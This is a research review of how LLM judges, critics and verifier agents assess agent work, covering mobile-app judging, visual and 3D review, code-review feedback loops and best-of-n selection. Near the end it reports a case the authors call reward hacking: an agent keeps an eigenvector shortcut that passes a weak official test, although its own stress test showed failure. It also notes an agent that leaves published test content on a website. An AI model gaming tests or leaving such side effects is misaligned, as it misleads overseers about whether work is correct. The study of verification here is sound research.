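A judge can do well with a fixed set of screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs in which agents operated Android apps, and human annotators labelled each run a success or failure. They compared six judges, five of them adapted from existing benchmarks. The sixth was a simple judge that received the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots spaced evenly over the run.

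One of the more elaborate judges, from the A3 benchmark, broke the task into sub-goals and then looked for evidence of each in successive groups of screenshots. The table shows the judges' percentage agreement with the human labels.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | 90.9 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
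| Best of the other five | 89.8 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| A3 sub-goal judge | 83.7 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

The simple judge came first with three of the five models and was within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. The sub-goal judge did worse with every model, by 3 to 13 points. Breaking a task into parts can introduce mistakes, because the model may invent a requirement or leave one out.

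The number and size of the screenshots also affected the result. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini reached 91.2% with 16 larger images and 86.6% with 192 very small ones. Adding text descriptions of the screen made little difference. A developer may therefore gain more from preparing a better packet of evidence than from adding investigation steps.

None of the six judges could operate the phone, so the comparison doesn't show whether a reviewer agent would do better. With GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five adapted judges were wrong on each of 48 runs. In seven of these, the main problem was a change that the screenshots didn't show. A reviewer agent might do better in such cases, because it could check for the change by querying the app's data or opening another screen.

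### When the evidence is already in the prompt

Many older tests of AI judges ask the model to choose the better of two answers to a question, so there is no final state to inspect. You et al. compared eight systems on three benchmarks of this type. Five count as agentic under the survey's broad definition. The other three are reasoning reward models, which are trained to reason about two answers before choosing one. The scores are percentages.

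| System | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM | Reward model | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Reward model | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
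| Think-RM | Reward model | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

The agentic systems had no consistent advantage over the reward models. TIR-Judge, which can run code while it reasons, led on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but two of the reward models were slightly ahead on JudgeBench. The other four agentic systems scored below all three reward models on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The results were mixed even on mathematics, where running code should help. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored 91.9 and the best reward model scored 83.9. On the mathematics part of JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 71.8 and the best reward model scored 83.2.

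Most of these systems have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Their scores reflect training as well as design, because the reward models and TIR-Judge were trained specifically for judging, whereas Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent used the general model Qwen3-8B. Multi-Agent Verification also assigns different aspects of an answer to different judges and adds up their approvals, which is not the same as looking for new evidence.

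### When tools help to compare two answers

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Apple that adds tools to existing judges. A model first decides whether each answer would benefit from a web search, code execution or a mathematics check. The system runs the selected tools and passes their results to a model that chooses between the answers. If no tool seems useful, the system returns the original judge's choice.

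For long factual answers, the researchers planted errors in one answer of each pair. With a short prompt, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 63% of the time, and adding the tools raised this to 81%. A longer prompt from ArenaHard, another benchmark, has the judge write its own answer first. With that prompt, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools, and the tools added only two points. Better instructions could therefore provide most of the tools' apparent benefit without any new evidence.

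The result was much clearer on difficult programming problems. Without tools, the judge with the ArenaHard prompt chose the correct program only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, and adding tools raised this to 72%. All the judges without tools favored the incorrect programs, written by GPT-4, over the correct ones, taken from an existing dataset. The programs were already in the prompt, but running them produced new evidence about what they did.

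The tools did not always help:

- **Hard arithmetic problems:** The judge with the ArenaHard prompt beat every version with tools, and those versions were right only about 56% of the time. On another mathematics benchmark, the tools did improve on that judge.
- **Simple programming tasks:** Accuracy fell by up to nine points. The GPT-4-type judges already scored above 97% without tools, so there was little to gain, and the code checks may have added errors.
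- **General chat and safety questions:** Accuracy fell by no more than about two points, partly because the system returned the original judge's choice 74% of the time.

The models in these tests ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models. The researchers examined 30 of the system's errors by hand. In nine, it chose the wrong tool, such as a fact check when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the judge made the wrong choice both with and without tools.

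## Does choosing its own viewpoint help a reviewer of visual work?

A reviewer that can move a camera, scroll a page or press a button can find errors that fixed images don't show. It is less clear whether this makes its verdicts more accurate. A direct test would show one judge the same finished work twice, once in fixed images and once with control of the view, and count its mistakes each time. None of the experiments below does this. The closest one gives free and fixed cameras to agents that build objects. Others suggest that measuring the work can matter more than finding a better angle.

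### What fixed images leave out

Suppose an agent has modeled a living room in 3D, and a grader receives one picture taken from the doorway. If the sofa has no back, or a lamp floats behind an armchair, the picture may not show the error. Adding cameras reduces the problem, but the developer has to place them before knowing where the errors are.

Some errors appear only when someone uses the work. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefCraft*, a benchmark of 300 web-design tasks, that a single screenshot can't show what happens when a user clicks a button or moves the pointer over it. In one task, the model Grok 4.6 built a music sequencer that followed the requested design, but its save function lost the user's edits, which a screenshot of the page at rest would not reveal.

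An image can also be right even though the work behind it is wrong. VisualBench is a set of 18 visual and interactive tasks from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. One task is to build a drawing program that can cut one shape out of another and leave a new outline the user can edit. An agent could fake the cut by masking part of the original shape, and the picture would look correct. Human raters are therefore told to move a point after the cut and see whether the outline follows.

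Small details can disappear too. If a six-meter wall fills an image 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 6 mm, so a 3 mm gap between a shelf and the wall may not show. A closer view or a larger image would reveal it.

### A fixed script or a free camera

RefCraft uses a script fixed in advance to reach hidden page states. In each task, an agent receives a written request and screenshots of one to five existing web pages, then builds a new page that borrows from them as instructed. A browser-automation tool runs the script on the finished page, performing the scrolls, clicks, pointer movements and typing needed to reach the states that the grading criteria concern. Along the way, it takes screenshots and a standard set of measurements, such as whether a control changes the state of the page. A program decides the criteria that have an exact answer, such as the difference between two colors,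 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rates the rest from 0 to 3 using the relevant screenshots and measurements.

The script tests every page built for a task in the same way, but it can't follow up on anything unexpected. If an agent puts the save button inside a menu, a script that looks for it on the main page may never reach it. A reviewer agent could open the menu. Shi and colleagues cite RealDevWorld (2025), which evaluates software by automatically testing its interface, as one sign that agentic verifiers are becoming more important.

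*3DCodeFactory* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) produces training data for agents that build 3D scenes in code, and it has to reject bad scenes without a reference model to compare them with. An agent is free to rotate, zoom and reposition the camera to suit the scene. It collects views from the angle of a reference image, overall views from several sides, close-ups, and views specific to the task. While the camera moves, the agent also checks for flickering and for objects that pass through each other. A visual judge then scores the collected images against the reference image and a rubric. Another agent reads the code, runs test scripts and tries each interactive control.

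In this design, the judge resembles a grader working from evidence that an agent gathered after looking at the work. The agent, rather than the judge, chooses each view, but the developers decided in advance which four kinds of view it must collect.

Both teams compared their system's verdicts with those of human experts:

| | RefCraft | 3DCodeFactory |
|---|---|---|
| How it chooses views | Script written in advance for each task | Agent that moves the camera |
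| Work in the test | 100 web pages | 300 results from 150 3D tasks |
| Experts | 10 web developers | 3 specialists in 3D modeling |
| Verdicts on single items | Weighted kappa of 0.64 on criteria | 87% precision and 91% recall in rejecting defective work |
| Broader judgments | Correlation of 0.75 with the experts' task scores | 77% agreement on which of two results is better, or whether they are equal |

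Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. RefCraft's kappa was 0.72 for visual attributes, 0.55 for interaction and 0.47 for overall style. Interaction may have scored lower than visual attributes because the script missed some page states, or because the judge misread what the script had captured.

Part of 3DCodeFactory's precision came from an adjustment to its scores. Its visual judge scored objects with complicated curved surfaces too low, so 3DCodeFactory added up to 0.06 to the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the object's complexity. Precision rose from 74% to 87%, while recall fell from 92% to 91%. A correction this small can only change verdicts close to the pass mark, so many of the wrongly rejected scenes must have been borderline.

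The system as a whole also selected better training data. A model trained on the runs the system kept scored 70.1 on BlenderWorld, a benchmark of 3D construction tasks, compared with 63.9 for a model trained on randomly chosen runs from the same tasks.

These results support each checking procedure as a whole, but they don't show how much the choice of views contributed, because each comparison with experts used only one way of collecting views. The figures in the two columns also measure different things on different kinds of work, so they can't show whether a script or a free camera is better.

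### Free and fixed cameras for agents that build

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *3DHarnessBench*, did vary the camera, but their agents were builders. They asked seven models to recreate 100 objects as code for Blender, a 3D modeling program, with four levels of access to the original:

- one fixed picture
- four fixed pictures, taken 90 degrees apart
- control of the camera, without access to the object's measurements
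- control of the camera and the ability to query dimensions, distances and other geometric data

All seven models produced better shapes with four fixed pictures than with one. When a free camera replaced the four pictures, a measure of 3D similarity to the original rose by up to 16% for the strongest agents and fell by up to 17% for the weakest. Further tests showed that much of this gap came from how the agents handled the viewing interface rather than how they reasoned about 3D shapes. All seven produced their most accurate geometry when they could also query measurements.

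If reviewers behave the same way, a weak model might judge better from four well-chosen pictures than with a camera it can't use properly. But a builder has to understand the entire object, while a reviewer may need only one good look at a suspicious joint. The free-camera setting also used a different interface to Blender, so the camera wasn't the only difference between the settings.

### An error that no camera can show

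Long, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Right Is Not Being Right*, studied agents that watch a video of a real room and rebuild it in Blender. They score each rebuilt room against a laser scan of the real one:

$$G = 100\sqrt[3]{S \times V \times L}$$

$S$ measures how well the surfaces match, $V$ how well the distances from each viewpoint match, and $L$ how well the furniture is placed. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a low value for any of them lowers the overall score.

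To test this score, the researchers introduced errors into three accurate scenes. In one test, they enlarged the scene and its camera setup together by a factor of 1.25. Every render stayed the same, but $G$ fell by 58.5 points.

The reason lies in how a camera forms an image. Take a point that is $X$ meters to the right of the camera, $Y$ meters above it and $Z$ meters in front of it. A simple camera with focal length $f$ draws the point at

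$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right).$$

Enlarging everything by 1.25 multiplies $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same number, which cancels:

$$\frac{f \times 1.25X}{1.25Z} = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

Suppose one end of a sofa is 1 meter to the right of the camera and 4 meters in front of it. After the change, it is 1.25 meters to the right and 5 meters in front. The ratio of the two distances is still 0.25, so the sofa appears in the same place and at the same size in the image. But an 80 cm gap between the sofa and the wall has become 1 meter in the model. Someone who relied on the model might buy a 90 cm cabinet that doesn't fit the real gap.

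More viewpoints don't reveal that the room has been enlarged, because every picture of the enlarged room matches a picture from some camera position in the original. A reviewer needs to compare a length in the model, such as the distance between two corners, with the true length. It could also place the camera at a known real-world position and compare the render with a photograph taken there, but then the known position supplies the true length. If the reviewer can query the model's coordinates, it can measure the distance between the corners without taking a picture.

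Rotating, moving and removing furniture lowered $G$ sharply but barely changed an automatic measure of how similar the rendered video was to the original. A person or a capable model might well notice a missing chair in a render, so this result shows a weakness of the similarity measure rather than of images in general.

The same measure did poorly on real reconstructions. Long and colleagues rescored more than 2,000 public reconstructions from 54 combinations of model and settings. Render similarity and geometric accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 across the averages of the 54 combinations, but the median correlation across rooms within a single combination was only 0.10. Render similarity can therefore help to rank systems, but it is almost no help to a reviewer deciding whether a particular room is accurate.

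### Looking and measuring in 30 rooms

Long and colleagues then tested whether agents build more accurate rooms when they can look at their own renders. Working from video alone, the three main models scored between 41 and 51, well below the 76 scored by a surface computed automatically from the same video.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the agents an error report. Each time an agent saved its scene, a program traced lines from the video's estimated camera positions to the first surface they hit. It compared these surfaces with 3D points that another model had estimated from the video. The report gave the share of the visible surface within 10 cm of the points and listed up to five objects with the largest errors, with a distance and direction for each. In the control runs, the program ran the same check but didn't show the agent the result.

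The table gives the average effect on $G$. The first two columns compare the final scenes of agents that could and couldn't view their renders. The last column compares how much the scenes improved from the first save to the final version, with and without the report.

| Model | Viewing renders, video only | Viewing renders, with recorded camera positions | Error report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +2.1 | −0.5 | +3.9 |
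| GPT-6.1 Sol | +4.6 | −1.9 | +5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1.7 | −2.3 | +2.8 |

Letting the agents view their renders had little effect on geometry. There were three declines, but the only change statistically distinguishable from zero was Sol's gain of 4.6 points. Astra took an average of 112 turns when it could view its renders, up from 64, but its geometry didn't improve. Viewing helped more with appearance. When the agents had the recorded camera positions, appearance moved closer to the video on all five measures for all three models, and 8 of these 15 changes were statistically clear.

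The logs show a likely reason. The agents carefully measured the points they received and used them to place objects, but after the first save they rarely checked the scene against those points. Each of the three models did so in at most two of 30 runs. The error report made this comparison for them, using only information they already had. Agents that saw the report went on to edit 39% to 68% of the objects it listed, compared with 10% to 19% in the control runs, where the report was hidden from them.

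The gains from the report were statistically clear for Terra and Sol but not for Astra, whose final scenes were almost equally accurate with and without it. One badly misplaced room accounts for part of Sol's gain, which falls from 5.5 to 3.7 points when that room is excluded. The researchers designed the report on the same 30 rooms they used to test it, so it may work less well on other rooms.

In another test, the researchers enlarged or shrank the supplied points and camera positions by up to 25%, and the agents' rooms changed size almost in proportion. An error report based on the same altered points would show little error, even though every length in the room was wrong.

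In all these trials, the agents checked their own work, so the results show which information helped a builder correct its scene. A separate reviewer might make better use of the pictures. Viewing is also sometimes more useful to the builder than it was in these trials. In RefCraft, GPT-6 Astra's web pages improved from 47.4 to 52.1 points between the first version and the last, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improved from 30.7 to 37.1. The agents had seen their pages rendered before the last version, but they had also made more tool calls, so viewing may not explain the whole gain.

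### Screenshots or a description of the screen

A reviewer of office documents can similarly either look at a screenshot or take measurements from the accessibility tree, a text description of on-screen elements. AJ-Bench's reviewer got the exact position of the moved image from this tree.

In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash as reviewers, screenshots combined with the file's contents worked best for Excel, and screenshots alone worked best for Word. Screenshots may be more useful for Word because many of the errors there concern how the page looks, while reviewing a spreadsheet may require both the exact contents of the cells and their layout. The researchers suggest that giving a reviewer both kinds of input can add distracting noise and repetition. However, there were so few runs for each program that some of these differences could be due to chance.

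### A critic that has to look

VisualBench tests whether a separate reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues call a critic, improves visual work. Seven models built things such as a platform game, a simulated piece of cloth and a page for exploring sales data. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, could enter the agent's workspace and run its own checks, but it couldn't change the work. It sent its findings to the agent, which revised the result. Human raters compared the revised version with one made without added verification, and they didn't know which was which. They had instructions for trying out each item, such as shaking the cloth hard to see whether the simulation broke down.

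The researchers varied whether the critic saw only the task and the agent's changes or also the full trace of the agent's work. In half of the designs, the critic also had to inspect the result visually. The table gives the net preference for the reviewed version, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the critic received | All seven models | Qwen3.8-Max | Average of the other six |
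|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | +21.2 | +82.8 | +11.0 |
| Changes, with required visual inspection | +23.8 | +90.5 | +12.7 |
| Changes and trace | +13.2 | +71.1 | +3.6 |
| Changes and trace, with required visual inspection | +21.6 | +92.0 | +9.8 |

One model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for more than half of the average gain in every row. In the row where the critic saw the trace but didn't have to inspect the result visually, it accounts for about three quarters. Its gains here are also far larger than the 2 to 13 points it gained from independent review on the study's coding tasks. Perhaps its unreviewed work often had a defect that the critic could easily find. Review still helped the other six models on average, but by much less than the overall averages.

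Telling the agent to check its own work did not have the same benefit. When the initial instructions asked it to render the result and try out the main interactions, raters slightly preferred the work made without these instructions, by 3.2 points. Reminders after each edit had the same result, and a request near the end to recheck the work gave a gain of only 2.7 points.

Requiring visual inspection added 2.6 points to the overall average when the critic saw only the changes. With about 250 comparisons per design, that equals three or four losses turning into wins, which could easily be chance. When the critic also saw the trace, the gain was 8.4 points, or about 6 for the six models other than Qwen3.8-Max. A critic with a long written record may rely more on the agent's account, so an instruction to look at the result could make more difference.

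Every critic had access to the workspace and could have rendered the result without being told to, so this test doesn't compare critics that looked with critics that didn't. Whether the critic saw only the changes or also saw the trace, required inspection improved the result for five of the seven models and made it worse for two. DeepSeek V4-Flash's score fell from +12.5 to +4.8 when the critic saw only the changes, and from +10.0 to −3.6 when it also saw the trace. Each model had only about 36 comparisons per design, so changing a single loss to a win would raise its score by 5.6 points.

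## Does agentic review lead to better finished work?

If a reviewer reports that the workbook still holds the old sales figures, the agent then has to fix the mistake by saving the right file without damaging anything else. Developers can return the reviewer's findings to the agent so that it can repair the result, or they can run the task several times and keep the attempt with the best verdict. Both approaches have raised success rates on coding tasks, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the reviewer's tools.

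### Spotting a mistake and getting it fixed

Suppose that a share $p$ of finished runs is correct. The reviewer has a detection rate of $D$ and a false-alarm rate of $F$. The agent then repairs a share $r$ of the faulty runs it gets back and breaks a share $b$ of the correct ones. The success rate changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)Dr - pFb.$$

With the invented values $p=0.6$, $D=0.8$, $F=0.2$, $r=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, review adds 8.4 percentage points. A perfect reviewer, with $D=1$ and $F=0$, would raise the gain from 8.4 to 12 points. Keeping the original reviewer but doubling the repair rate to $r=0.6$ would raise it from 8.4 to 18 points.

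This is why *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing such actions at equal numbers of attempts. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies critics that step in while an agent is still working, and finds that an unneeded interruption can derail work that was going well. Even perfect prediction of failures would have added at most 4 to 8 points, because correcting an agent mid-run has drawbacks of its own.

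In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measure how often AI code review leads to a fix. They turned 234 comments by human reviewers into tests that the original code fails. An AI review tool comments on the same code, a coding agent revises the code using those comments, and the tests show whether the revision fixed what the human had noticed. Comments from Claude Code led to a passing revision for 32% of the tests, Devin's for 25%, PR-Agent's for 23% and Codex's for 20%. For 59% of the tests, none of the four tools' comments led to a passing revision.

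In one case, Claude Code noticed that a database field allowed only 200 characters and suggested a higher limit. The human had asked for a field type with no limit, so the revised code failed the test. A model used to compare the two comments marked them as raising the same concern.

A tool could give good advice and still have a low pass rate. The tools often raised different concerns from the humans, and annotators judged 77 of 92 sampled comments useful. Most of the tests also inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so a good fix can fail because it is written differently.

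### Seventeen ways to add checking

Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell and Alibaba team that built VisualBench, ran the largest comparison of repair methods. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench, which involves command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified, which involves repairs to real software projects. Without added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

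The designs fall into four layers. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the cost without added checking.

| Layer | What happens | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | The prompt tells the agent to run and check its work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
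| Reminders (3 designs) | Messages during the run tell the agent to test its recent changes | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gates (8 designs) | When the agent tries to finish, a message sends it back to check or continue | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× for designs that reject the work | 1.48–1.56× for designs that reject the work |
| Independent review (4 designs) | A separate critic inspects the live workspace and returns its findings | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

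The costs of independent review include the critic's work and the agent's revisions. They stayed low partly because every critic ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a sixth as much per input token as the most expensive coding models in the study.

The published percentages imply about 85 runs per model and design on each benchmark, so one extra success raises a model's score by just over one percentage point. The standard error of a gain averaged across seven models is, by a rough calculation, at most about three points. The gains from independent review are therefore probably real, but differences of one or two points between designs could easily be due to chance. The gains might also differ on the full benchmarks, because the researchers used the models' earlier success rates to help select the tasks.

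### Which models benefited?

The next table gives the smallest and largest change for each model across the four independent-review designs, in percentage points.

| Coding model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +10.7 to +19.0 | −1.1 to +4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +6.7 to +13.3 | +2.3 to +5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 to +9.5 | −3.4 to +5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 to +14.3 | 0.0 to +6.9 |
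| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.0 to +7.1 | −3.4 to +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −1.2 to +8.3 | +13.8 to +20.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +5.4 to +11.9 | +6.9 to +13.8 |

Of the 56 combinations of model, review design and benchmark, 45 show a gain, six show no change and five show a loss. The losses are small enough to be due to chance. On SWE-bench, Kimi accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the average gains for the four designs fall from between 3.9 and 6.6 points to between 1.9 and 4.8. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular model will improve by the average amount.

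### What should the critic see?

As on VisualBench, Zhang and colleagues showed some critics only the task and the agent's changes, and others the full trace as well. They also varied how critics chose what to check. "Task-first" critics drew up their checks from the task alone, while "claim-guided" critics also looked for claims and assumptions in the agent's work and tried to disprove them. The table gives the average gains.

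| Critic | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Task-first, changes only | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task-first, changes and trace | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided, changes only | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Claim-guided, changes and trace | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Showing critics the trace as well as the changes raised the gain on Terminal-Bench by about 2.5 points for both task-first and claim-guided critics. On SWE-bench, it lowered the gain by 2.7 points for task-first critics and raised it by one point for claim-guided critics. Neither type of critic was consistently better. Including the trace also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. The researchers recommend showing only the changes by default, which also gave better results on VisualBench.

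### How the repairs happened

The most useful findings included a failing example that the agent could reproduce. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. The Python version passed the tests the agent ran, but the critic then tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The program wrote a minus sign, which COBOL's unsigned field leaves out, making the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the problem, fixed the number format and passed the official test.

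A correct diagnosis can also come too late. On another task, the critic found that a program didn't finish its cleanup after a user canceled it. GLM-5.2 was still working on the repair when it reached the 45-minute limit.

Further review helped on average. This experiment used claim-guided critics that saw only the changes:

| Review | Terminal-Bench success rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
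| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Using four critics at once cost less than four rounds of review because the agent received all the objections together and revised its work once. A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

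### Did the critic's tools make the difference?

Zhang and colleagues never tested a critic without tools. Every critic could run commands in the live workspace and was instructed to test the work by running it. The gain therefore can't be credited to tools, because it could also come from a fresh model reading the task or from the extra work that an objection prompts.

Results from one completion gate suggest that extra work helps even without a review. The gate told the agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had taken place. When the gate could also send this message after 80% of the time limit, it raised success by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, compared with 9.5 and 6.6 points for the best critics. On SWE-bench, the false rejection therefore helped almost as much as a real review, though it cost about half as much again as the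 original run.

In one run, this false rejection led MiniMax-M2.5 to make an error that a critic found in another run of the same task. The agent had to write a search pattern for dates on lines that contain an IP address, but its pattern missed dates that came before the address. Extra work can also cause damage. After being asked to recheck its work, Kimi tested a website by publishing test content, did not remove it and failed the task.

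A critic without tools can help too. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic from Salesforce that reads the task and the agent's recent record but never opens files or runs commands or tests. It reviews the work every few turns, and also when the agent gets stuck or tries to finish. Audits, which are separate model calls, reject advice that the record doesn't support and check that a problem is gone before the critic drops it. The table gives the success rates of Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

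| Setup | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Critic without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Critic with audits | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

The critic's greater ability may explain part of the gain, but not all of it. When Qwen3.8-27B served as its own critic, its DeepSWE score still rose by 6.2 points. The critic could also have the agent run a particular test, so some of the evidence came from the agent's tools.

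Opera's gains of 4.0 to 8.9 points are similar to those from Zhang and colleagues' critics, but the tasks, models and timing differ. Neither study directly tested whether tools help, which would require giving the same critic the same unfinished or faulty work with and without tools and comparing the repaired results.

Mei and colleagues also found that stronger agents made more use of the advice. With Opera, they solved more of the tasks they had always failed without a critic than weaker agents did, but they also failed more of the tasks they had always solved without one.

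### Checking claims during the run

Agent-as-a-Verifier does use tools, and it can return a counterexample while the agent is still working. Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the verifier:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
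| CyberGym, finding inputs that crash vulnerable software | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and nine only without it. Such an uneven split is unlikely to be due to chance. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent first gave the same wrong answer with and without the verifier, and that answer differed from the right one by about $10^{-15}$. A numerical check could not distinguish the two values, but the verifier disproved the answer analytically, and the agent using it corrected the answer.

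Runs with the verifier also took about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks the system could send an agent back up to three times if it tried to stop without a verdict. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the results with those of an unassisted agent given the same extra time.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

For selection, Sun and colleagues used 445 recorded runs, five for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Every run had passed on 50 tasks and none had passed on three, so the choice of run mattered only for the other 36, which had mixed results.

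| Selection method | Model | Successes on the 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grader that reads transcripts and writes scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 |
| Grader that uses the probabilities of possible scores | DeepSeek V4-Flash | About 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 |

Agent-as-a-Verifier beat the grader running on the same model by six tasks. The grader read only transcripts, while the verifier could also test a reconstruction of the final state, so the gap reflects both investigation and extra evidence. Agent-as-a-Verifier beat the stronger scoring method by only about two tasks. That comparison is less direct because the scoring method's result comes from its developers' release and uses a different model.

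The scoring rule may also favor Agent-as-a-Verifier. When several runs tie for first place, the task counts as a success if any of them passed the official test. Two runs with the verdict "verified" always tie, because every condition holds for both and the tie-breaker has nothing to compare. The grader's finer scores probably produced fewer ties.

When a good run and a bad run tie for first, the benchmark counts a full success, but a user who picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting the good one, so each such tie overstates the result by half a task. If 12 of the 30 successes were ties of this kind, the expected number of good picks would fall to 24 and the lead over the grader on the same model would disappear. Four such ties would erase the lead over the stronger method. In the most extreme tie, five runs are level and only one is good, which overstates the result by 0.8 of a task.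 Eight of these ties would erase the larger lead, and three would erase the smaller one. Sun and colleagues don't report how many ties there were.

The verifier's six failures had three causes. In two cases, it accepted a faulty run because it relied on something the agent had produced. In two, it rejected the only passing run because it applied a requirement too literally. In the other two, it couldn't run the decisive check, for example because the check needed an image model that wasn't available.

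### A run that passed the official test

One of the runs that Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected had passed the benchmark's official test. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ and a matching vector $v$. The task stated the condition for a correct answer:

$$Av \approx \lambda v$$

For a two-by-two matrix with top row $(a,b)$, the agent's program used the shortcut $v=(b,\lambda-a)$. This is valid in exact arithmetic when $b$ isn't zero, but it can fail when the computer rounds its numbers. The verifier found this example, shown here with rounded entries:

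$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-5.4\times10^{23} & -5.4\times10^{23}\\ -0.53 & 0.93\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\lambda$ and $a$ differ by less than one, but near $10^{23}$ the computer can only store numbers about 67 million apart, so it stored both as the same number and $\lambda-a$ became zero. After scaling, the program returned $v=(-1,0)$. The second entry is then 0.53 in $Av$ but zero in $\lambda v$, so the condition fails. A standard numerical library gave a valid answer for the same matrix.

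The official test missed the error because it checked correctness on only one ordinary random matrix of each size. It timed the program on 100 more matrices per size but did not check those answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned the reward without meeting the stated goal. The agent kept the shortcut even though its own stress test had reported a failure of this kind. That doesn't show that it meant to cheat on the test, and few users would need such an extreme matrix. But the task set no limit on the size of the entries, so the verifier was right to reject the work. A benchmark that relies on the official test would count that rejection as a mistake.

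### Learning from earlier reviews

Developers can also use review to improve later work. Mei and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful runs under Opera's guidance. When it then worked without a critic, its success rate on unfamiliar SWE-Bench Pro projects was 38.9%, up from 28.7% before training. Training it instead on runs by the larger model that had served as the critic gave a similar 39.5%, but cut its Terminal-Bench score from 23.6% to 7.9%. Training on the guided runs left that score roughly unchanged, at 25.8%.

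Written advice had less consistent results. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, turned experts' diagnoses of failed proofs into instructions for new agents. On 31 programs, GPT-5.6 Luna produced 19 acceptable proofs with this guidance and 15 with generic advice of the same length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 16 with the guidance and 18 with the generic advice, and both models' differences could be due to chance.

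### Code review in everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 reviewing only the changed lines of code with GPT-5 that could read the whole project and run code. In OpenAI's evaluation, the reviewer with more access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading the whole project from the effect of running code.

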